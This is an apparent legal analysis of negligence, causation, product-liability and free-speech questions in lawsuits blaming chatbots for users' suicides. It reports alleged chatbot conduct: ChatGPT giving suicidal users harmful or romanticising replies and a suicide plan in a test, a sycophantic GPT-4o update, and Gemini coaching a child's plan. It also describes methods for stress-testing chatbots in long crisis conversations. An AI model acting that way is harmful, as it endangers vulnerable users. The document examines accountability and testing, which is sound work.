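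Delay could cost far more than the tests. If waiting a month had cost $100 million, the extra testing would have had to prevent about eight deaths to justify the delay. But not all of a company's loss from waiting is a loss to society. Google would have gained the business of any customers who switched to it from OpenAI, and OpenAI's existing users could have kept using the older models. OpenAI could also have launched on time with a limit on conversation length until it finished testing.

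A court could find OpenAI negligent even though other companies tested no more than it did. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), two tugs lost their barges in a storm because they had no working radios and missed the weather warnings. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time. Judge Learned Hand still held the tugs' owners liable, reasoning that a whole industry can be too slow to adopt an available device.

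A California court reached the same result in a case about a beauty parlour chair that collapsed under a customer. The manufacturer hadn't checked the metal legs for cracks, though a careful look would have revealed the one in this chair. It argued that jurors needed evidence of what other manufacturers did. Justice Shenk (1942) answered in *Sheward v. Virtue* that other manufacturers' failure to make such tests would be no excuse.

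An industry's habits are still evidence of what is practical, and so are a company's own. OpenAI's six months of testing GPT-4 are therefore relevant to whether it could have tested GPT-4o for longer. OpenAI could answer that it knew much less about GPT-4's risks beforehand than about GPT-4o's. But GPT-4o's more expressive conversation created a separate danger for lonely users, and testing GPT-4 couldn't show how the new model would respond to them.

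### Which tests were possible in May 2024

Breach depends on what a careful company could have done at the time, and the tools have improved greatly since then:

| | May 2024 | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Single messages | A tester could write messages from people in crisis and score the replies | Researchers have published sets of questions that clinicians rated for risk |
| Long conversations | Staff or hired testers could hold them, or follow a script in which the user gets worse | Simulated users can hold thousands of conversations cheaply |
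| Scoring | Clinicians could read the transcripts | Automated judges can do much of the scoring, and researchers have compared them with clinicians |

The basic method of testing was already old, though it would be unfair to blame OpenAI for not running tests that nobody had invented. In 2016, researchers told Siri and other phone assistants that they wanted to die and recorded the answers. In December 2023, Thomas Heston published a test in which simulated patients grew steadily more depressed while talking to 25 mental-health chatbots based on ChatGPT. The chatbots were slow to refer the patients to a human.

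OpenAI also had reason to think that a chatbot might behave worse as a conversation grew longer. In February 2023, Microsoft limited its Bing chatbot, which ran on an OpenAI model, to five exchanges per conversation because very long ones could confuse it. A company that knew this and had millions of vulnerable users should have tested its chatbot in long conversations about suicide before launch. OpenAI may have done so, but its 2024 report on GPT-4o gives no results from such tests.

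OpenAI's duty to test GPT-4o continued after launch. It had eleven months between the model's release in May 2024 and Adam Raine's death, which was enough time for a company with its resources to run the long test conversations it might have missed before release. It also kept changing the model during those months. According to Tech Justice Law, updates in November 2024 and January 2025 made GPT-4o's writing more natural and better tailored to the user.

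### Whether a test would have prevented the death

Causation is the hardest element to prove. To connect a missing test to a death, a family has to show that the test would have found the fault, that the company would have acted on it, and that the person would then have lived. Suppose jurors think each of these is 75% likely if the ones before it are true. The chance that all three are true is 0.75 × 0.75 × 0.75, or about 42%, which falls short of the "more likely than not" standard. A claim can therefore fail even when every part of it is plausible, although jurors rarely calculate the odds this way.

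*A reasonable test would have found the fault.* If one long conversation in 50 went seriously wrong, a test of 100 such conversations would have an 87% chance of producing at least one failure (1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰). The fault would probably have been easier to find than that, since the Center for Countering Digital Hate's 2025 test produced a suicide plan after 65 minutes.

The date of the fault is a bigger problem for the claim about launch week. The Carrier complaint describes ChatGPT's replies to Alice as appropriate throughout 2024, including the months after GPT-4o became her default model, and attributes the change to later updates. If that is right, even a thorough test in May 2024 might have missed the fault because it didn't exist yet. The family would do better to argue that OpenAI should have tested each update.

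*Valentine* is less of an obstacle here than it looks. The long-term effects of an implant take years to appear, and by the second trial more than 30 studies had found no significant link between implants and the kind of illness Valentine had. A language model can be tested again in an afternoon. If OpenAI still has the relevant versions of its model, with their prompts and settings, a court could order it to let experts run the missing tests, and the jury could see what those tests would have shown.

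*The company would have acted on the result.* OpenAI's record on this is mixed. It launched the flattering GPT-4o update of April 2025 despite some testers' misgivings, then withdrew it within days. A company can't easily defend itself by arguing that it would have ignored a bad result, since a reasonable company would not have. It can argue that no good fix existed. But OpenAI reported in October 2025 that it had cut failures in hard conversations about suicide by more than half. That improvement took the help of many clinicians, though, and might not have worked as well a year earlier.

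*The person would have lived.* OpenAI's points about Adam's earlier suicidal thoughts and his other sources of information are most relevant here. Under Californian law, the family has to show that ChatGPT was a substantial factor in his death, though not necessarily the only or main one, and that he would probably have lived without OpenAI's negligence. Most people at high risk of suicide survive, so his earlier suicidal thoughts don't prove that he would have died anyway, but they make it harder to say what difference a better reply would have made. The best evidence for his parents is his reported wish that his family would find out and stop him, because a chatbot that encouraged him to tell them might have led them to do so.

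This part of the claim might be easier to prove in some other states. Under a rule called loss of chance, courts in states such as Massachusetts award damages for medical negligence that reduced a patient's chance of survival, even if the patient would probably have died anyway. California appeals courts have rejected the rule, and it is uncertain whether any state would extend it to chatbots.

### Suicide as an intervening cause

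Courts traditionally treated suicide as a deliberate act that broke the causal link between someone's negligence and the death. New Hampshire's highest court still applied this general rule in *McLaughlin v. Sullivan* (1983), with exceptions for defendants who had custody of the person or had caused an uncontrollable impulse. A California appeals court similarly held in *Tate v. Canonica* (1960) that a negligent defendant is liable if it caused a mental illness that produced an uncontrollable impulse, but not if the person understood the act and could have stopped.

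This test fits the chatbot cases poorly. Many of the users were already ill, so their families can't easily show that the chatbot caused the illness. Someone who writes to a chatbot for months about whether to live also may not look like a person acting on a sudden impulse.

The families' best answer comes from hospital cases. In *Meier v. Ross General Hospital* (1968), the California Supreme Court held that a hospital must take reasonable care to prevent a patient from harming himself if it has reason to think he may do so. If a precaution is meant to prevent suicide, it makes little sense to excuse a failure to take it because the person died by suicide. The same logic applies to a self-harm safeguard. But a hospital has accepted responsibility for a patient's care, and OpenAI will argue that it has accepted no such responsibility for its users.

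OpenAI's misuse argument faces a similar difficulty. A company that bans the use of its product for suicide has evidently foreseen that some people will try, and manufacturers generally have to allow for misuse they can foresee. A jury could still assign part of the fault to the user or to others, which in California would reduce the damages in proportion. But jurors may be reluctant to assign much of the fault to a suicidal 16-year-old.

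### Deaths that would have happened anyway

Some users of any very popular product will die by suicide, whatever the product does. Worldwide, about nine in every 100,000 people die by suicide each year. At that rate, about 70,000 of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users in October 2025 would die by suicide within a year. So neither a few dozen lawsuits nor the fact that someone used ChatGPT on the day they died can show that it raises the rate of suicide.

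Statistics could in principle help to settle the question. If people who received a certain kind of reply died at R times the rate of similar people who didn't, the share of deaths among them attributable to the reply would be roughly

(R − 1) ÷ R.

If a drug raises the risk of an injury by half, it accounts for a third of the injuries among people who took it. That share passes one half only when the drug more than doubles the risk, which is why some courts want evidence that a drug at least doubled the risk before accepting that it probably caused a particular injury. Nobody has measured the effect of harmful chatbot replies on the risk of self-harm, and doing so would be hard because the people most at risk are also the most likely to be having such conversations.

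The families also have the saved chats, a kind of evidence that drug cases usually lack. These show what the user asked, what ChatGPT answered and sometimes what the user did next. If a chat showed that someone had given up a plan and took it up again after a reply, that would be better evidence about that death than any average across users. The chats can also help the defence, as OpenAI's count of referrals does. Both sides need to give the court the whole record, because a few selected messages can make almost any long conversation look harmful or harmless.

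Damage is the only element rarely in dispute. In California, close relatives can claim for lost companionship and financial support. The Raines' claim includes funeral costs and the support Adam might have given them as an adult. The Carrier complaint also seeks punitive damages and damages for Alice's suffering before she died.

### Breach of a statute

Breaking a safety law can help prove negligence. Under California's Evidence Code, a court presumes a defendant was negligent if it violated a statute and the violation caused the kind of harm the statute was meant to prevent to someone the statute was meant to protect. The defendant can rebut the presumption by showing that it did what a reasonable person trying to obey the law would have done. In many other states, an unexcused violation is negligence in itself, while in Massachusetts it is only evidence of negligence.

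Several complaints accuse OpenAI of violating section 401 of California's Penal Code, which makes it a felony to deliberately aid, advise or encourage another person to commit suicide. The Carrier complaint cites the section to support a claim under the state's unfair competition law, not to prove negligence. The remedies under that law are mainly court orders and the return of money, so the claim wouldn't compensate a family for a death.

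The word "deliberately" is a serious obstacle on either route. In *McCollum v. CBS* (1988), parents blamed Ozzy Osbourne's music for their son's suicide. A California appeals court ruled against them and found no violation of section 401, because nobody had intentionally taken part in the events leading to his death. ChatGPT's replies were written to one person, so they are much more direct than a song. But a company that fails to test its product is usually careless, which is very different from deliberately encouraging suicide. A family would need evidence that people at OpenAI knew what the model was telling suicidal users and chose to let it continue.

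Another California statute, section 1714.46 of the Civil Code, is more useful to the families. It bars defendants that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. OpenAI can still dispute foreseeability and causation or argue that others were at fault.

The Carrier complaint also accuses OpenAI of practising psychotherapy without a licence. Even if true, that would do little to prove negligence, because New York's highest court held in *Brown v. Shyne* (1926) that a missing licence doesn't by itself show that treatment was careless.

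The newer chatbot laws could matter more in future cases. If a Californian user dies and the company had no suicide protocol, the family could ask the court to presume negligence. From July 2027, families might make the same argument if a company has not assessed the risks of a product open to minors. They would still have to prove that the missing protocol or assessment contributed to the death.

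### Whether testing creates evidence against the tester

Companies reasonably worry that testing a chatbot could hurt them in court. If a company finds dangerous replies and launches anyway, a plaintiff's lawyer will show the test results to the jury, while a company that never tested has no results to hand over. In the Gilead case, Groban accepted that drug companies might avoid early studies if the results could later support negligence claims, and suggested that car manufacturers might likewise avoid research into new safety features.

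A company's own safety tests can be used against it in court. In *Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Co.* (1981), Ford's crash tests helped prove that it had known the Pinto's fuel tank was vulnerable. The jury awarded $125 million in punitive damages, which the trial judge cut to $3.5 million. Under California law, such damages require clear and convincing evidence of malice, oppression or fraud, which can include conscious disregard for safety. A bad test result that a company ignored can be strong evidence of such disregard.

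But Ford's problem was selling the car despite the results. Finding and repairing a fault gives a company evidence that it took care, and a company that did not test may still be liable for faults a reasonable test would have revealed. It is also harder for a chatbot company to stay unaware of faults than for a drug or car maker, because each dangerous reply may be saved word for word in a user's account.

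The worry is more justified when a company finds a fault that it can only partly fix. Every chatbot will sometimes give a bad reply, so every accurate test record contains failures, and a jury that sees one terrible transcript may not care that it was one in 10,000. Companies may respond by having lawyers supervise the tests in the hope of keeping the results confidential, which would also withhold the results from researchers and other developers.

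Groban's reasoning doesn't easily apply to these cases. The plaintiffs wanted Gilead to continue developing a different drug, and he left ordinary negligent design claims untouched. Testing a product that people already use is much more like checking the legs of a chair than developing a different drug. Legislators could still reduce the legal risk for companies that test honestly, for example by barring plaintiffs from using a failed test to prove negligence if the company fixed the fault before release and published the result. That protection shouldn't cover a company that knew about a dangerous fault and launched without fixing it.

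## What courts have decided so far

As of early December 2026, no jury appears to have decided whether a chatbot company was to blame for a user's suicide. Judges have ruled mostly on which court should hear a case and whether a claim can go ahead. When a company asks a judge to dismiss a claim (California's state courts call this a demurrer), the judge assumes that everything the family alleges is true and considers whether the law would then offer them any remedy. A family that wins at this stage still has to prove its allegations.

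### Garcia v. Character Technologies

The leading ruling came on 21 May 2025, in Megan Garcia's suit over the death of her son, Sewell Setzer III. He had started using Character.AI in April 2023, shortly after turning 14. According to Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*, Garcia alleged that the company had designed the app to pass itself off as a real person and even a lover. Character.AI, its two founders and Google asked Anne Conway, a federal judge in Florida, to dismiss the suit. She dismissed a claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress but let most of the other claims proceed.

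Character.AI argued that it provides a service, not a product, which would have defeated the product liability claims. Judge Conway treated the app as a product, but only for claims about defects in the app itself "rather than ideas or expressions within the app" (quoted in Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law*). Courts have long made a similar distinction for books. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), a federal appeals court held that a publisher wasn't liable to readers who became seriously ill after relying on its mushroom guide, because the ideas in a book aren't a product.

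That distinction works well enough for a missing age check, which is design, or a single remark about suicide, which is expression. It is much harder to apply to a model's tendencies. The flattery in OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o came partly from a training reward the company chose, but users encountered it only in what the chatbot wrote. Conway's ruling doesn't settle whether such flattery is a design defect, as a family would argue, or expression, as the company would.

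She also let the negligence claim proceed. The legal blog AI Laws explains that under Florida law, a duty of care arises when someone's conduct creates a general and foreseeable risk of harm to others. California courts weigh the seven *Rowland* factors instead, so they can't simply adopt her conclusion about duty.

Conway also kept Google in the case. Garcia alleged that Google had supplied cloud computing and hardware, and that its language model was central to making the characters seem human. Conway accepted that this could make Google liable as the maker of a defective component. The same reasoning might apply to a company that sells API access to its model, if an app built on the model harms someone. But suppliers usually aren't liable for what others build with a sound component, and Garcia alleged that Google was much more closely involved than an ordinary seller.

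Conway refused to allow an immediate appeal in July 2025. The parties settled before trial, according to *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* (Dupré, 2026). No appeals court reviewed the ruling, and other judges are free to disagree with it.

On 12 October 2026, Character.AI announced that it had filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy and would seek a buyer under court supervision. A bankruptcy filing automatically pauses most lawsuits against the company, and people with unresolved claims have to compete with its other creditors for its remaining money. The pause doesn't normally protect other defendants, so families in similar cases have more reason to sue a wealthy supplier such as Google. The right to sue under the new state laws may also be worth little against a small maker of companion apps, because it may be unable to pay.

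### The ChatGPT Product Liability Cases

California has grouped many of the suits against OpenAI into Judicial Council Coordination Proceeding 5431, the ChatGPT Product Liability Cases. Each plaintiff keeps a separate case, unlike in a class action, but one judge manages the exchange of evidence and decides the legal questions the cases share.

The courts first joined twelve cases, according to the ruling, San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re* (2026). Judge Stephen Murphy signed it on 3 February, four days after the hearing. He left out a thirteenth case because the court had received no information that the lawyers had given proper notice of it. This probably explains why Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026) gives the number as thirteen. Mealey's *California Court Coordinates 10 Product Liability Actions Involving ChatGPT* (2026)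 describes an initial batch of ten.

The original request covered eight cases. Five concern a death, and three come from people who say ChatGPT harmed them psychologically. Only two involve minors, 16-year-old Adam Raine and 17-year-old Amaurie Lacey, according to The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a legal blog. A law limited to minors, like Adam's Law, would not have covered most of these plaintiffs. The four cases that Murphy added include one from the estate of Suzanne Adams, whose son killed her.

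OpenAI supported coordinating the cases under one judge, while the Raines and Adams's estate opposed it. The Raines had sued more than two months before the families who asked for coordination, and would lose that lead by joining them. Judge Murphy ruled that the cases had enough in common for one judge to manage, but didn't consider whether ChatGPT was defective or OpenAI careless. He paused all twelve cases until a permanent judge took over, and nobody could file further challenges to the complaints during the pause.

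Judge Ethan Schulman, who now oversees the cases, approved a leadership team for the plaintiffs' lawyers in August 2026 and warned them to avoid "undue disagreement or delay", according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026). Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) reported that the proceeding had grown to 33 cases by 1 December. There appears to be no public ruling on a demurrer yet, and no trial date.

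One of the newest cases could test OpenAI's later safeguards. Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon, died in April 2026, six months after OpenAI updated GPT-5's responses to people in distress. His father alleges that ChatGPT brought up dark philosophical ideas unprompted and romanticised the deaths of ancient thinkers. When Mathias asked whether he should kill himself, ChatGPT allegedly did not end the conversation or alert anyone.

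Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents the family, says Mathias had no history of mental-health problems. If that is right, OpenAI can't point to earlier suicidal thoughts in his case, as it does in Adam Raine's. But Mathias's father has spoken of "a few conversations" over three months, which would be far less than Adam's use. OpenAI could argue that so little contact is unlikely to have caused Mathias's death.

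### Whether ChatGPT is a product

The most important shared question before Schulman is whether ChatGPT is a product. If it is, the families can win by proving that its design was defective, without having to prove that OpenAI was careless. OpenAI's filings call ChatGPT a "software-based service", according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). Earlier rulings on apps, which National Law Review and SCOCAblog describe, point in different directions:

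| Case | How the judge classified the app | Effect on the claims |
|---|---|---|
| *Jacobs v. Meta* (California, March 2023) | Facebook is more like a service | Ended a claim of negligent design |
| *Social Media Cases* (California, October 2023) | Social media platforms aren't products | Ended the product claims but not negligence |
| Federal social media litigation (November 2023) | Individual features can be products | Let some product claims continue |
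| *Neville v. Snap* (California, 2024) | Neither label describes Snapchat well | Let the product claims continue |
| *Garcia* (Florida federal court, May 2025) | Character.AI is a product as far as its design is concerned | Let the product claims continue |

None of these rulings binds Schulman, since they all come from trial courts. The feature-by-feature approach seems the most sensible, because it focuses on the part of the software that allegedly caused the harm. The families have prepared for this approach in their request for coordination, where they blame ChatGPT's stored memory, humanlike mannerisms, constant availability and tendency to agree with users.

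Even if the families win this point, they still have to prove a defect. Under California's two tests, a product's design is defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect, or if the design's risks outweigh its benefits, taking into account whether a safer alternative was feasible. National Law Review suggests that language models may not fit this analysis well, because no particular line of code produces a particular reply. It quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who wrote in 2025 that nobody knows precisely why a model chooses certain words over others.

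That makes it hard to claim that OpenAI should have programmed ChatGPT to answer one message differently. It is much less of a problem for claims about memory, session limits or alerts to parents, because engineers can add or remove these features without understanding the model's inner workings. A family could also run the same conversations through two versions of the model. If the later version fails much less often, that is evidence that a safer design was possible, though not necessarily at the time the person died.

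### Cases in other courts

Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself, which led to two lawsuits. The one in the coordinated state proceeding concerns Adams's death and also names Microsoft, OpenAI's business partner, as a defendant (Fortune, 2025). In the other, *Lyons v. OpenAI Foundation*, Soelberg's estate is suing in federal court over his suicide. OpenAI asked Judge Richard Seeborg to dismiss or pause the federal case because the state court was already dealing with much the same facts.

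On 13 April 2026, Judge Seeborg refused to halt the federal wrongful death suit against OpenAI in favour of a similar state case. A federal court can do this only in exceptional circumstances, and he had "substantial doubt" that the state case would resolve everything in the federal one. Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026) explains his reasoning. A failure-to-warn claim depends on which risks OpenAI knew about, and it may have known different things about suicide than about violence towards others. A company's separate test results for the two risks could therefore become important evidence.

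The ruling allows the case to continue but doesn't address whether OpenAI is liable. It also means two judges in San Francisco may each have to decide whether ChatGPT is a product under California law. Seeborg would have to predict how California's Supreme Court would rule, and his prediction wouldn't bind Schulman.

Courts have decided even less in the other federal cases. Families from Tumbler Ridge filed seven suits in San Francisco in April 2026, according to Michigan Public (2026), and the judge has yet to rule on whether OpenAI had a duty to warn. It is unclear whether the court hearing *Gavalas v. Google* has ruled on any of the claims.

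In November 2026, a second suit over Gemini reached federal court in California. A North Carolina couple allege that Google negligently released a dangerous version of Gemini on school-issued laptops, and that the chatbot "coached" their 13-year-old daughter's suicide plan (Law360's *Google Sued Over Claims Its School AI Fueled Suicide Plot*). The school's role could complicate the case, because Google may argue that the school was responsible for choosing and supervising the software. The parents can answer that a company supplying schools hardly needs age prediction to know that children will use its product.

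Plaintiffs are filing new suits faster than courts are issuing rulings. Private plaintiffs filed five against OpenAI in one week of October, by Bernard and Hendrix's count, alongside the eight from state attorneys general.

### What the social media verdict means for chatbots

The closest verdict to one about chatbots came in March 2026, when a California jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in *K.G.M. v. Meta*. The case belongs to a coordinated proceeding, like OpenAI's, before Judge Carolyn Kuhl of Los Angeles Superior Court. She ended the product claims in October 2023, in *Social Media Cases*. She wrote that applying product law to social media would be like fitting "a four-dimensional peg into a three-dimensional hole", because social media isn't tangible and people use it too differently for the usual tests of a defect to work.

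But Kuhl considered negligence flexible enough for new technology and let that claim go to trial. If Schulman decides that ChatGPT is a service, the families would have a good argument that their negligence claims should go to trial too. In *Jacobs v. Meta*, however, a California judge used the same classification to end a negligence claim.

The verdict is also evidence that jurors will blame a company for how it designed its software, even when much of the harm is psychological. In the same month that K.G.M. won, jurors in New Mexico also found a social media company liable for harm to minors, according to Bloomberg Government's *Federal MDL Trial Tests Liability for Social Platforms* (2026). But jury verdicts don't bind other courts, and the losing companies can appeal.

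Social media plaintiffs complained about features such as endless scrolling and had to avoid blaming the companies for what other users posted, whereas the families suing OpenAI complain mainly about what ChatGPT itself wrote. This makes it easier to connect OpenAI to the harm, but also gives the company a stronger argument that the suits are really about speech. The harm is different too. K.G.M. alleged addiction and damage to her mental health, which build up over years of use, while a family whose child died has to prove that the child would have lived but for particular replies or the lack of an alert.

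The social media litigation gives some idea of how long this may take. Kuhl ruled on the product claims 29 months before the K.G.M. verdict. If Schulman made a similar ruling in January 2027 and his cases moved at the same pace, the first verdict would come around June 2029. Schulman may be faster because he has far fewer cases. Kuhl has nearly 3,000 and has scheduled her next round of trials for March 2027, according to Daily Journal's *Judge sets two new social media addiction trials for 2027*.

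### Section 230

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, passed in 1996, protects online services from being treated as the publisher of "information provided by another information content provider". If someone posts a dangerous message on Facebook, the victim can generally sue the person who wrote it but not Meta. The law defines a content provider as anyone responsible, even in part, for creating or developing the information.

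That definition is the main problem for a chatbot company. When ChatGPT answers a suicidal user, the reply is written by a model whose answers OpenAI shaped through training, not by another person. Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested during a 2023 Supreme Court hearing that Section 230 might not protect AI-generated text, but his remark was not a ruling.

A company could reply that the model learned from text other people wrote and responds to what the user types. This argument is weak when the model writes something new, since human authors also learn from other people's books. It is stronger when a chatbot quotes a web page word for word, or when a user has written the instructions for a companion character, though in that case the company's model still supplies most of the words.

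Social media companies have a better claim to this protection, but Meta still had to go to trial. Kuhl ruled in 2023 that Section 230 didn't entirely bar the plaintiffs' claims, and in 2024 she decided which features they could blame. When Meta raised the defence again in K.G.M.'s case, she found that it had offered no new persuasive argument.

No court appears to have ruled on whether Section 230 covers a chatbot's own replies to a suicidal user. Judge Conway didn't decide the question in *Garcia*, where the companies relied on free speech instead. In *Walters v. OpenAI* (2025), a Georgia defamation case, ChatGPT had falsely told a journalist that a radio host was accused of embezzlement. OpenAI won without needing Section 230, because the judge found that the host couldn't prove the kind of fault that defamation law requires.

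### The First Amendment

The free speech defence is more serious. The First Amendment limits damages awards as well as censorship, and courts have repeatedly used it to reject suits that blame a song, film or game for a death. For example, a California appeals court relied mainly on free speech when it rejected a suit over Ozzy Osbourne's music. Chatbot companies argue that their chatbots' replies deserve the same protection, and that users have a right to receive them.

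Conway accepted part of this argument. She allowed Character.AI to rely on its users' right to receive speech, but was "not prepared" to hold that the chatbot's output was speech "at this stage" (Free Speech Center). In her view, the companies had failed to explain "why words strung together by an LLM are speech" (Futurism). She left the question open and might have answered it differently after seeing more evidence, but the case settled first.

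Free speech advocates think the judge in *Garcia* should have protected the chatbot's output. FIRE, a civil liberties group, calls her treatment of the issue cursory in its piece *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*. *Is Chatbot Output Speech?* (2025), from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, also criticises the decision. Law professor Eric Goldman warns in his blog post *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* that early wins like Garcia's may give plaintiffs false hope.

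The critics have a point. If the right to free speech belongs to the reader, it isn't obvious why the writer needs a mind or an intention. A student who asks ChatGPT about the causes of suicide has the same interest in the answer as one who looks it up in a book. A rule that chatbot output is never speech would also let a government ban chatbots from criticising it.

But the families don't need a rule that broad. A court can require reasonable care over age checks, session limits and alerts to parents without judging any idea, because these features aren't statements of opinion. Speech also loses protection in some circumstances, as two criminal cases about suicide show. In *Commonwealth v. Carter* (2019), Massachusetts's highest court upheld the manslaughter conviction of a young woman who had pressed her boyfriend to kill himself, and rejected her free speech defence. In *State v. Melchert-Dinkel*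 (2014), Minnesota's highest court struck down a ban on "encouraging" or "advising" suicide but upheld the ban on assisting it.

The Minnesota court's reasoning would give a family a stronger case over replies that gave practical help than over replies that agreed life was hopeless. But both convictions involved a person who acted deliberately, while most of the claims against OpenAI allege carelessness, and neither decision establishes that careless words are unprotected speech.

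The two defences also undermine each other, because a company using Section 230 has to argue that the words came from someone else, while a company claiming its own free speech rights has to argue that the words express its own choices. In *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), a ten-year-old had died attempting a dangerous challenge that the app recommended to her. A federal appeals court ruled that Section 230 didn't protect TikTok's recommendations because they were the company's own expression. A chatbot company can avoid the contradiction by relying only on its users' right to receive information, as Character.AI did in part.

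The next First Amendment ruling may come from one of the suits over the Florida State University shooting. OpenAI has asked a federal court in Florida to dismiss the suit, and the widow of a man who died has argued that the First Amendment doesn't protect the company, Law360 reported. Her case concerns help with an attack on other people, so a decision for either side would apply only partly to replies about suicide.
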